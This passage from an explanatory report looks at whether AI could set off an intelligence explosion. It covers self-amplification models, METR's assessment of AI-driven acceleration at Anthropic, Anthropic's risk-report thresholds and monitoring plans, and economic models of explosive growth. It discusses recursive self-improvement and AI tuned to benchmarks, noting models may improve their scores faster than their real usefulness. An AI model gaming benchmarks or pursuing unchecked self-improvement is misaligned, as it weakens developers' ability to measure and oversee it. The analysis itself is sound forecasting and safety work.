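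Eth and Davidson think that training time would delay an explosion, but probably not stop it. If algorithms became 30 times more efficient, a laboratory could split the gain, training a model three times faster and making it effectively ten times larger. Developers can also improve a finished model with better instructions, better tools or brief extra training. Laboratories choose long training runs today partly because they lose little by waiting, and they would choose shorter ones if models became outdated in weeks. It is unclear whether ever shorter runs would be enough to keep progress accelerating.

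Burtsev adds that self-amplification can end by itself, because research gets harder as a method approaches its limits. A new method may then restart it. Self-amplification can also spread across companies. If a gain at either of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.7 within that laboratory and adds 0.4 at its rival, neither laboratory has a self-amplifying loop alone, but together they reach 1.1.

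### Research judgement

AI systems may become excellent at writing code and running experiments well before they can judge which experiments are worth running. In Tadepalli's model, if AI can do half of all research tasks, research output can rise at most about sixfold, however many chips are available. At 90%, the limit is about 370-fold. These limits assume that doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another. If it can't, the limits fall to twofold and tenfold.

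The same problem can arise within the algorithms. Suppose training consists of two processes, each using half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that process a hundred times more efficient, training would still need just over half the original compute. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts, in which progress speeds up until the part that AI can't improve holds it back. They think AI will help most where ideas are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new kinds of network.

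AI's research judgement seems to be improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test that compared human researchers' and Claude's choices about what to do next in AI research. Claude models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. However, Anthropic was testing its own models, and choosing the next step in an existing project is easier than choosing a research programme.

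If AI's judgement surpassed that of the best people, it could cause an explosion that Tadepalli's model doesn't cover, because better judgement enters the model only as extra efficiency on the task. The acceleration also doesn't require AI to work without people. In Burtsev's formula, *χ* is high for a laboratory whose staff check AI's ideas quickly and put the good ones into the next model. With *a*/*σ* at 1.33, raising *χ* from 0.6 to 0.9 lifts the reproduction number from 0.8 to 1.2, even if the AI stays the same.

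### Running many agents in parallel

The case for an explosion relies on many AI researchers working at once. Naam points out that the models rest on generous assumptions about what additional researchers contribute. In Eth and Davidson's example, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. In a 2026 paper, Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast (a *λ* of 1.4).

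Actual returns to adding agents may be much lower. If output is proportional to the number of agents raised to the power 0.5, doubling output takes four times as many agents. With an exponent of 0.2 it takes 32 times as many, and with 0.1 it takes 1,024 times as many. Returns could also be logarithmic, so that going from 10,000 agents to 100,000 adds no more output than going from 1,000 to 10,000. If each doubling of efficiency needs a fixed percentage more research than the last, logarithmic returns can't sustain the loop.

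Naam thinks the experiments so far show that large teams of agents have logarithmic returns or worse on harder problems. He accepts that agents are useful for working through many separate problems quickly, and that the data are thin. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to produce its Navier–Stokes proof, but we can't tell from the number of agents how much the last 9,000 contributed.

His objection applies more strongly to the models' assumptions about *λ* than to the estimates of *r*. Human researchers also duplicate one another's work, so past data on software already include that waste. AI agents would lower *r* only if they wasted more effort than people do. Copies of one model might well waste more, because they tend to have the same ideas, but they can also share what they learn much faster than people. Few experiments have compared large teams of agents with large teams of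 people on real research, so nobody knows which effect is larger.

### Is AI research like mathematics?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI will soon improve at AI research as abruptly as it did at mathematics. He thinks both fields contain many overlooked results that a persistent researcher could find by connecting ideas from neighbouring areas. Both also let developers check answers automatically and give AI thousands of rounds of practice. Since AI already works about ten times as fast as a person and never stops, he estimates that each automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human.

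Patel was less confident about this kind of training in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, where he described himself as "moderately bearish in the short term" (Patel, 2025). He argued that if AI were close to learning as people do, laboratories would not need to build special practice environments for one skill after another. The mathematical results of 2026 are a good reason to think he underestimated the method.

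The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas expect diminishing returns to dominate. They find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They conclude from an economic model of recursive self-improvement that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

Patel's argument is mainly about *L*, the amount of research labour in the Jones equation, while Garicano and Imas's is about *β*, how quickly research gets harder. A one-time 50-fold increase in labour would speed up progress, but for progress to keep accelerating, the AIs doing the research would have to keep multiplying or improving faster than the research got harder. This is possible even if each doubling takes more work than the last, as in Eth and Davidson's example of an explosion. Garicano and Imas's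 result counts against an explosion only to the extent that the work required grows faster than AI's ability to do it.

The comparison with mathematics is weakest when it comes to checking results. A computer can check a formal proof with little computing power, but finding out whether a new training method works may take a large experiment. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research spending, as in the earlier calculation, 50 times as much labour raises research output only about 3.7-fold. Patel's comparison is much more convincing for work that needs little computing power to test, such as making existing models cheaper to run. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires that kind of efficiency, so rapid gains there would matter a great deal.

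Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in easily checked work, such as software and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than one across all of AI's abilities. AI might then become very good at improving its own scores while its other skills advanced more slowly. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that if better software can't sustain the acceleration alone, AI that also improves chip design and production might still sustain it, though at a slower pace.

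## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Whether AI research can keep accelerating by itself depends partly on how much AI contributes to it now, and AI companies hold most of the evidence on that. In autumn 2026, METR examined Anthropic unusually closely from the inside and found that the company's pace had roughly doubled. METR concluded that AI was probably the main reason.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

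METR worked on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but did not pay METR.

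The data covered models that the public has never seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones (Models 2, 3 and 4), which finished training between July and October 2026.

METR measured progress mainly with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The table compares this figure with the alternatives.

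| Calculation | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

The 95% interval covers noise in the scores but not uncertainty about the method. Other reasonable methods give anything from almost no acceleration to a near tripling, so the choice of method matters at least as much as the noise. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic's own figure of 1.7 is lower because METR added newer, unreleased models. METR's overall judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes it to most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project.

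### Why METR thinks AI is the main cause

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic used more compute each year, but it had also done so before October 2025, and steady growth in compute produces steady progress. Compute could explain the change only if it had started to grow much faster. If training compute had been growing fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, compute would have had to grow about 37-fold a year to make capabilities rise 1.9 times as fast with the same efficiency gains. METR had Anthropic's internal figures, so such a change would have been hard to miss.

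METR's published statement covers only training, but laboratories also use compute for experiments. Faster growth in the computing power available to researchers could therefore still have helped.

METR also considered other causes. Rodriguez reports that a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a big research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but that METR did not think these could explain why it has lasted so long. A single breakthrough raises the scores of every later model by about the same amount, so to keep scores rising faster for a year, a laboratory needs a continuing supply of breakthroughs or something that speeds up all its research.

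METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. If the causes simply add up, then without AI, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of about 1.9 times. METR says the 80% figure is substantially uncertain. It thinks AI's share has grown over time and that other factors probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025.

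Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview, the model that first persuaded many outsiders that progress was speeding up, fits this timing. According to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic interviewed the people behind the model's main advances, who said they had made them without significant help from AI. Even in October, staff told METR that AI mainly assisted people and made few contributions entirely by itself, although METR saw "some signs" that this would soon change.

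### What readers can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's text, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It told METR it wanted to keep out anything "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that the redactions mattered, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

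Readers can therefore follow the argument from benchmark scores fairly well, but they mostly have to trust METR on the cause. METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it. An outsider who saw all the evidence might reasonably arrive at 50% instead of 80%.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that describing exactly what drives the acceleration would help competitors speed up, increasing the risks that worry METR. That is a fair reason for secrecy, though secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial position, as he acknowledged. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it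 was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

Later assessments may be easier to check. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. This separate team can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can redact only a few kinds of information, but these include some details of how its models work, so the causes of an acceleration could remain partly hidden.

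### Anthropic's own warning threshold

Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Before reaching it, the company plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor all activity in its AI development. In its public risk report of August 2026, which covered models up to 15 July, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

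The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate of the acceleration was just under two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. It also finds that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Boston 25 News quotes this criticism in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The difference between Anthropic's own estimate of 1.97 and the threshold of 2 is too small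 to measure, so the criticism is about wording. A reader told "not yet by a factor of 2" would not guess that the estimate was so close.

METR had been more critical of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. In May it judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and too coarsely worded to provide much evidence about the overall risk. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of the research itself.

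Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold since July depends partly on whether all of the acceleration counts or only the part that AI causes. Cotra thinks it has, though she describes the assessment as her METR colleagues' work. METR's central figures for October imply about 1.7 if only the part caused by AI counts, with a margin of error that easily includes two. On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its safety policy.

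### The laboratories' own measures

The companies publish several other figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's working software in May 2026, compared with a few percent before February 2025. This share could reach 100% without any gain in speed if engineers spent as long checking Claude's code as they once spent writing their own.

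The amount of code merged is more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimates from this increase that researchers are more than twice as productive under every standard economic model he tried, assuming that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025 (Kwa, 2026). His estimate appears in a personal note, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

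A simple calculation shows why eight times as much code can raise research output by much less than eightfold. Suppose coding makes up a third of a researcher's work, and output grows with the cube root of the amount of code. Eight times as much code then doubles output if nothing else changes. But if AI needs twice as many lines to do the same job, the amount of useful code only quadruples, and output rises to about 1.6 times its original level. The result therefore depends heavily on Kwa's assumption about code quality.

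Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates AI's role in R&D work on six levels, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while people oversee it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude led less than 1% of the measured work in February 2026 and 26% in August. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and worked fully autonomously on none of it.

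The rise is steep, but the 26% measures the share of work that AI leads, not how much faster research goes. If AI did that share instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The actual effect could be larger, since AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, since people still have to oversee the tasks that AI leads. The 26% figure also relies on ratings of the work by Anthropic's own models.

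OpenAI uses a milestone instead of an index. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set research priorities. By OpenAI's account, people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

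Under both companies' definitions, people choose the goals. Anthropic says Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still has large gaps in its judgement about what to pursue.

### From faster people to faster progress

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than any of these measures imply. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

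People also change what they do when a kind of work takes less effort. A researcher who uses AI to draw a dozen charts when one would have been enough can truthfully report a twelvefold gain on charts, but the other eleven may add very little.

*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60–80% of progress. The rest comes from larger training runs and spending on data.

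The following numbers are invented, apart from the 1.6 and a 70% share for algorithms, but they show how the gain shrinks:

| Step | Assumption | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | starting point | 1.6 |
| All research labour | engineering has an exponent of 2/3 | 1.37 |
| Algorithmic progress | labour has an exponent of 0.6, compute for experiments has the rest | 1.21 |
| AI progress | algorithms make up 70% | 1.15 |

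The same arithmetic gives a rough check on the staff's estimate. If all research labour at Anthropic were 12 times as productive, algorithms would improve 4.4 times as fast and models about 3.4 times as fast, well above METR's 1.9. METR attributes about a 1.7-fold part of that 1.9-fold speed-up to AI, which would require researchers to be a little over three times as productive. That gain is large but compatible with Kwa's calculation, and it is far below the poll estimates.

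### Evidence that AI helps less

METR's best-known result on this question, by contrast, was a slowdown. In a randomised trial in the first half of 2025, 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, and tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, reports that the developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24% and believed afterwards that it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had also predicted large savings.

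The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are long outdated, so the slowdown is weak evidence of AI's effect in late 2026. Their misjudgement of their own speed is more relevant. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but the developer believed it had taken 80, an error of about 1.5-fold. An error of that size would cancel a reported gain of 1.2-fold, but would only reduce a twelvefold gain to eightfold. Anthropic's staff would have to be much worse than those developers at judging their own speed for AI to be giving them no help.

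METR began a follow-up in August 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took about 4% less, and their range also included no effect. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because many developers had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. This had also made its method unreliable, since people who refuse to work without a tool can't serve as a comparison group. But as the first trial showed, developers' refusal to work without AI doesn't prove that it makes them faster.

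In a more recent test, *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 entire research problems, taken from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a success rate, but they fit Anthropic's own description of AI that is good at experiments and much weaker at judgement. Such an AI could still save a human researcher a lot of time.

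Naam's finding that OpenAI ran only 1.6 times as many experiments, despite using AI far more heavily, is harder to reconcile with METR's result. If algorithms improve in proportion to the number of experiments and account for 70% of AI progress, that increase would make progress about 1.4 times as fast, which is within METR's range but near the bottom. But some of the extra experiments may have come from extra chips, in which case AI contributed less.

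The two companies may also differ. METR's estimate comes from benchmark scores at Anthropic, while Naam's comes from everyday research at OpenAI. AI can improve quickly on well-specified tests but slowly on real work. If that explains the disagreement, Naam would be right to doubt how much the scores matter, even though METR would be right about the scores themselves.

### A jump, a better test-taker or a slow start

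The acceleration might have been a one-time jump. In spring 2026 Todd warned that Mythos Preview was a single data point and that the jump might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic couldn't repeat. An earlier acceleration also had an ordinary cause. Reasoning models were behind the faster progress that Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found on three of four measures.

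After a one-time jump, scores return to their old rate of increase from a higher level, whereas after a lasting acceleration they keep rising further above the old trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could support a one-time jump at Mythos, with little change otherwise. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out because their scores continue along the steeper trend.

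The new models are not equally strong evidence against a one-time jump. Model 2 gained little on Anthropic's index, though it scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for the company's researchers, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5, as Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The case against a jump therefore relies heavily on Models 3 and 4, which are only a few months old. It is a good case, but another year of models would make it much stronger.

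Scores could also rise faster than usefulness if Anthropic began to tune its models more heavily to benchmarks, by training them on tasks like those in the index. METR acknowledges that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. The speed-up falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes every developer, and METR offers tuning as one possible reason, since Anthropic's models may be less tuned than its rivals'. If tuning had inflated rivals' scores in the earlier period, the old industry-wide rate of improvement would look too fast and 1.4 would be too low.

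METR's other explanation for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier results understated its progress, which would make the company's old rate too low and the 1.9-fold speed-up too high. METR also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal rate were a quarter higher than its measured one, the speed-up would be 1.5-fold instead of 1.9-fold. Of the three rival explanations, a slow baseline is the hardest to dismiss, because testing new models can't establish what the old rate should have been. It would reduce the acceleration but not eliminate it, unless the old rate was understated by almost half.

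Most of this evidence fits a speed-up of between 1.3 and 2 times at Anthropic, with AI as a major cause. That is faster than many well-informed people expected. Mowshowitz writes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that Anthropic is now several months ahead of the scenario *AI 2027*. Mowshowitz adds that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

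That extrapolation assumes AI's contribution will keep growing. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment and has little confidence in this conclusion. If better models stopped adding to researchers' productivity, Anthropic would keep its faster pace but not accelerate further.

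## Whether machine labour could raise economic growth tenfold

According to growth theory, the scarcity of human labour holds economic growth down, and machines that could do human work would end that scarcity. Many economists accept this reasoning but doubt that growth will rise tenfold, mainly because they expect people to keep doing some of the work.

### Why extra machines stop helping

Economists often write output as

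*Y* = *A* × *K^α* × *L*^(1 − *α*)

where *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *A* is the level of technology. If *α* is 0.3, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only 23% (2^0.3), because the same people have to run twice as much equipment.

This limits how much an economy can grow through investment alone. Suppose a country has capital worth 2.5 years of output, invests 20% of its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year. Investment at first equals 8% of the capital stock, so the stock grows by 3% a year. By the time the stock has doubled, output has risen by only 23% and investment equals just 4.9% of the stock, which no longer covers the wear. Growth stops unless technology improves or the workforce expands. Trammell and Korinek explain that rich countries have kept growing since the Industrial Revolution by developing technology that raises each worker's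 productivity by about 2% a year.

### When output can buy workers

Now suppose machines can do everything workers do. Labour then grows in proportion to capital, so *L* = *cK* for some constant *c*, and the equation becomes

*Y* = *A* × *c*^(1 − *α*) × *K*

If machines can do the work that people do, doubling the number of machines doubles output, because some of the new machines can run the others. Returns to investment then no longer diminish, so the economy can keep growing even if technology never improves.

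Growth need not be fast, though. If a unit of capital still produced 0.4 units of output a year, as in the example above, growth would stay at 3% forever. To reach 30% with the same investment rate, a machine would have to produce enough in about seven months to pay for its own replacement. The growth rate therefore depends on how much a machine worker costs.

In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, which leaves out technological progress, growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI system that replaces one average American worker costs less than $150,000 × *s*^(10/7), where *s* is the share of output that the economy saves. They estimate the system's cost from the computing power of the human brain. Their best guess for the brain is 10^15 calculations a second, which costs about $15,000 at their hardware prices. At that cost, a saving rate of 20%, common in Western history, would be enough for growth to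 exceed 30%.

If the brain performs 10^16 calculations a second, a higher but still plausible estimate, the cost rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. That cost should fall, since computing prices halve about every two and a half years, or drop 16-fold in ten. But the calculation assumes that AI software becomes as efficient as the brain, and it leaves out the cost of robots. It makes explosive growth plausible but gives little indication of when that growth could start.

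Rising wages would eventually make machine workers profitable even if the machines never became cheaper. If a machine that could do any job cost ten times as much as a worker, and wages grew by 2% a year, firms would start buying such machines after about 116 years. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth will probably arrive eventually if machines can do all work, however expensive they are. AI matters for this century because it could bring the cost down long before wages rise that far.

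### Adding research done by machines

The analysis so far has assumed that technology stays fixed. If it improves at a steady rate, growth accelerates, because each machine can build more machines than before. If *A* rises by 5% a year in the example with 3% growth, output would at first grow by about 8% a year, then by 21% after 20 years and 35% after 30.

If machines also did research, *A* would improve faster. With the same technology, twice as many machines produce twice as much output, which pays for twice as much research. On the estimates Erdil and Besiroglu use, doubling research eventually raises productivity by about 25% (2^0.32), even though ideas are getting harder to find. Output therefore ends up 2.5 times as large, and the next doubling takes less time.

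These increasing returns are one of three drivers of explosive growth in Erdil and Besiroglu's review, along with the rapid expansion of the AI workforce and a one-time surge in output from automating many tasks within a few years. They consider the surge the weakest of the three arguments, because automation could take long enough to keep growth below 30% throughout.

Trammell and Korinek found that automating research alone is a less reliable way to raise growth, because the effect depends on how well many AI researchers can work in parallel.

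Combining the loops makes acceleration easier. Cunningham and his colleagues build on a 2026 paper by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, which they describe as modelling a network of research fields where progress in one can help another. They say it also includes the economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research.

An example with invented numbers shows how two weak loops can add up. Suppose that making algorithms 1% better directly speeds up research by 0.8%. It also raises output by 0.5%, and each extra percent of output buys enough chips to speed up research by 0.6%. The economic loop then adds 0.3%, for a total of 1.1%. Because the total exceeds 1%, algorithms improve at a rising percentage rate, which neither loop could sustain alone. The economic loop is slower than the research loop because chip factories take time to build.

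Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, also includes the economic loop, in which investment buys computing power, computing power lets AI automate more tasks, and the extra output funds more investment. Korinek and colleagues group GATE with the work on AGI-driven accelerations that they use as a benchmark for their most extreme scenario. Such a model is useful for checking whether an account of compute, automation and growth is consistent, but its forecast depends on how much compute each task turns out to need.

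### Land, energy and regulation

Investment cannot create more land, and it may not be able to supply enough energy or metal either. Trammell and Korinek include a fixed supply of land in their model. If natural resources earn 5% of all income, machines that replace labour raise capital's share from about a third to 95%. The fixed supply of land stops growth from accelerating forever, but with technology improving at 1% a year, growth still rises more than tenfold, from 1.5% to 20% a year (1% / 0.05).

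That result assumes that producers can economise on land as it becomes scarce. If they can't, the share of income going to resources will rise until growth stops. Trammell and Korinek don't expect this to happen soon, since resources earn less than 5% of income today and people use energy at under one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth.

Governments could also slow growth by restricting AI. Erdil and Besiroglu think restrictions are unlikely to block explosive growth, because they would have to last for decades and cover most of the world. Britain banned the export of some industrial machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers took machines and blueprints abroad from the 1780s to the 1840s. Chips may be easier to control than those machines were, since frontier AI needs large, visible data centres, though better algorithms would make the controls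 less effective.

Customers may also prefer that people do some kinds of work. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport, the arts and religious services. Even if a machine could teach a kindergarten class, parents might want a person to do it. Such preferences matter a great deal if the work that stays with people limits how much the rest of the economy can grow.

### Weak links

The most serious objection to explosive growth is that tasks complement one another. If a surgeon operates ten times as fast but preparing each patient takes as long as before, the hospital treats few extra people.

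The economist William Baumol observed that work whose productivity grows slowly becomes relatively expensive and takes a growing share of spending. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applies this idea to AI. Automation gives machines more tasks, which raises capital's share of income, but it also makes those tasks cheaper, which lowers that share. The two effects can balance, so an economy can automate nearly everything and still grow at a constant rate. Research tasks whose productivity grows slowly can likewise prevent explosive growth. But the model allows growth to explode if machines do every task in both production and research.

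Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the tasks that hold the rest back "weak links". Their formula gives the gain from making AI infinitely productive at a fixed set of tasks. It is simplest when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half. Divide the economy into automated tasks, with output *Y*₁, and all other tasks, with output *Y*₂. Total output then satisfies

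1/*Y* = *a*/*Y*₁ + *b*/*Y*₂

where *a* and *b* are constants. If *s* is the automated tasks' initial share of total costs, the first term on the right is a fraction *s* of the total. When *Y*₁ becomes infinite, that term disappears and 1/*Y* shrinks to 1 − *s* of its old value. Output therefore rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). Unlimited output of half the economy's tasks only doubles total output, and unlimited output of 90% of them raises it tenfold.

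For any elasticity *σ* below one, the factor is (1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)).

| Initial cost share of automated tasks | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (half of all paid labour) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use the 33% row to illustrate AI that does all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer. Even if this AI were infinitely productive, it would raise output by less than 20% at their preferred elasticity of 0.3.

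The size of the limit depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which nobody has measured well. Jones and Tonetti infer it from evidence on how easily capital replaces labour, for which they cite a recent estimate of 0.4–0.5. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45–0.87. If that range applied to tasks, automating half the economy would multiply output by anything from 1.8 to about 100. The elasticity between tasks is probably lower than the one between capital and labour, which also reflects firms moving tasks from people to machines. The top of the range is therefore unlikely, but the plausible range is still wide.

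### When workers move to the remaining tasks

The bound of 1/(1 − *s*) also assumes that the tasks AI can't do get no extra workers or equipment. In practice, automation would free people to do them. Erdil and Besiroglu allow all the workers and equipment from the automated tasks to move to the remaining ones. If only 10% of tasks remain, each gets ten times as many workers and ten times as much equipment. With an elasticity of one half, output then rises a hundredfold instead of tenfold.

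The higher figure assumes that people can switch occupations. A software engineer who loses her job can't rewire a house the next day, and some engineers may never want to do that work. The true gain probably lies between the two figures and moves towards the higher one as people retrain.

Even the lower figure, a tenfold rise in output, would mean growth of 26% a year if it took ten years, or 8% if it took 30. A hundredfold rise would mean 58% or 17%. Weak links therefore don't rule out a period of explosive growth, but they do mean that growth has to slow down afterwards if people still have to do some essential tasks.

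Erdil and Besiroglu's hundredfold gain depends on unlimited AI labour, but they estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers when they wrote. If AI could never supply more than nine times the present input to any task, even full automation would raise output only tenfold.

### What past automation suggests

Jones and Tonetti test their model on the American economy since 1950. They estimate that, task for task, machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people. Automation helps mainly by moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which keep improving. If firms had stopped automating new tasks after 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023.

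The evidence for these figures is thin. Nobody records which tasks firms automate each year, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, to estimate the rate of automation. They call this measurement "heroic". If the real rate were half the estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

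They then simulate a future in which machines do a growing share of both production and research. If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than with steady growth. Whether machines can eventually do every task makes almost no difference for 75 years.

In Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as those in the computer industry have. Growth then exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls back towards the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

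This faster case is less extreme than it sounds. It applies the best record of a single past industry to everything, and human researchers achieved that record. Machines could improve faster if AI did most of the research. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes a similar objection, expecting growth of at least 30% by 2040 because it predicts that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. The blog puts growth in the fastest scenario at 13% by 2040, higher than in the March version of the paper, which Jones and Tonetti marked as preliminary.

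However, the computer industry may be a poor model for work such as caring for a patient with dementia through a confused night. Jones and Tonetti give this as an example of work that people will keep doing for decades. Assuming that such work will progress as fast as computing ignores much of the difficulty.

### Four percent or thirty

People in the AI industry expect much faster growth than most economists do. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects some of their claims. Amodei says AI could push growth to 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30% or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100% a year.

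Moll and Imas, both economists, think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years and consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. They describe themselves as "extremely bullish on AI" and think an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but they have doubts about how capabilities turn into output.

They recommend asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before choosing a growth rate. The table applies this question to each claim, assuming the growth starts now and lasts.

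| Claim | Growth a year | Economy after 15 years (now = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Moll and Imas's baseline | 4–5% | 1.8–2.1 |
| Amodei | 10–15% | 4–8 |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% | 51 |
| Douglas | 100% | 32,768 |

The exercise shows how much a growth rate implies, and it makes 15 years of yearly doublings look absurd. It is weaker evidence against growth of 10–15% a year, because people who have lived with 2% growth will tend to guess low whether or not the theory is right.

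Moll and Imas also list five assumptions that must all hold for double-digit growth:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
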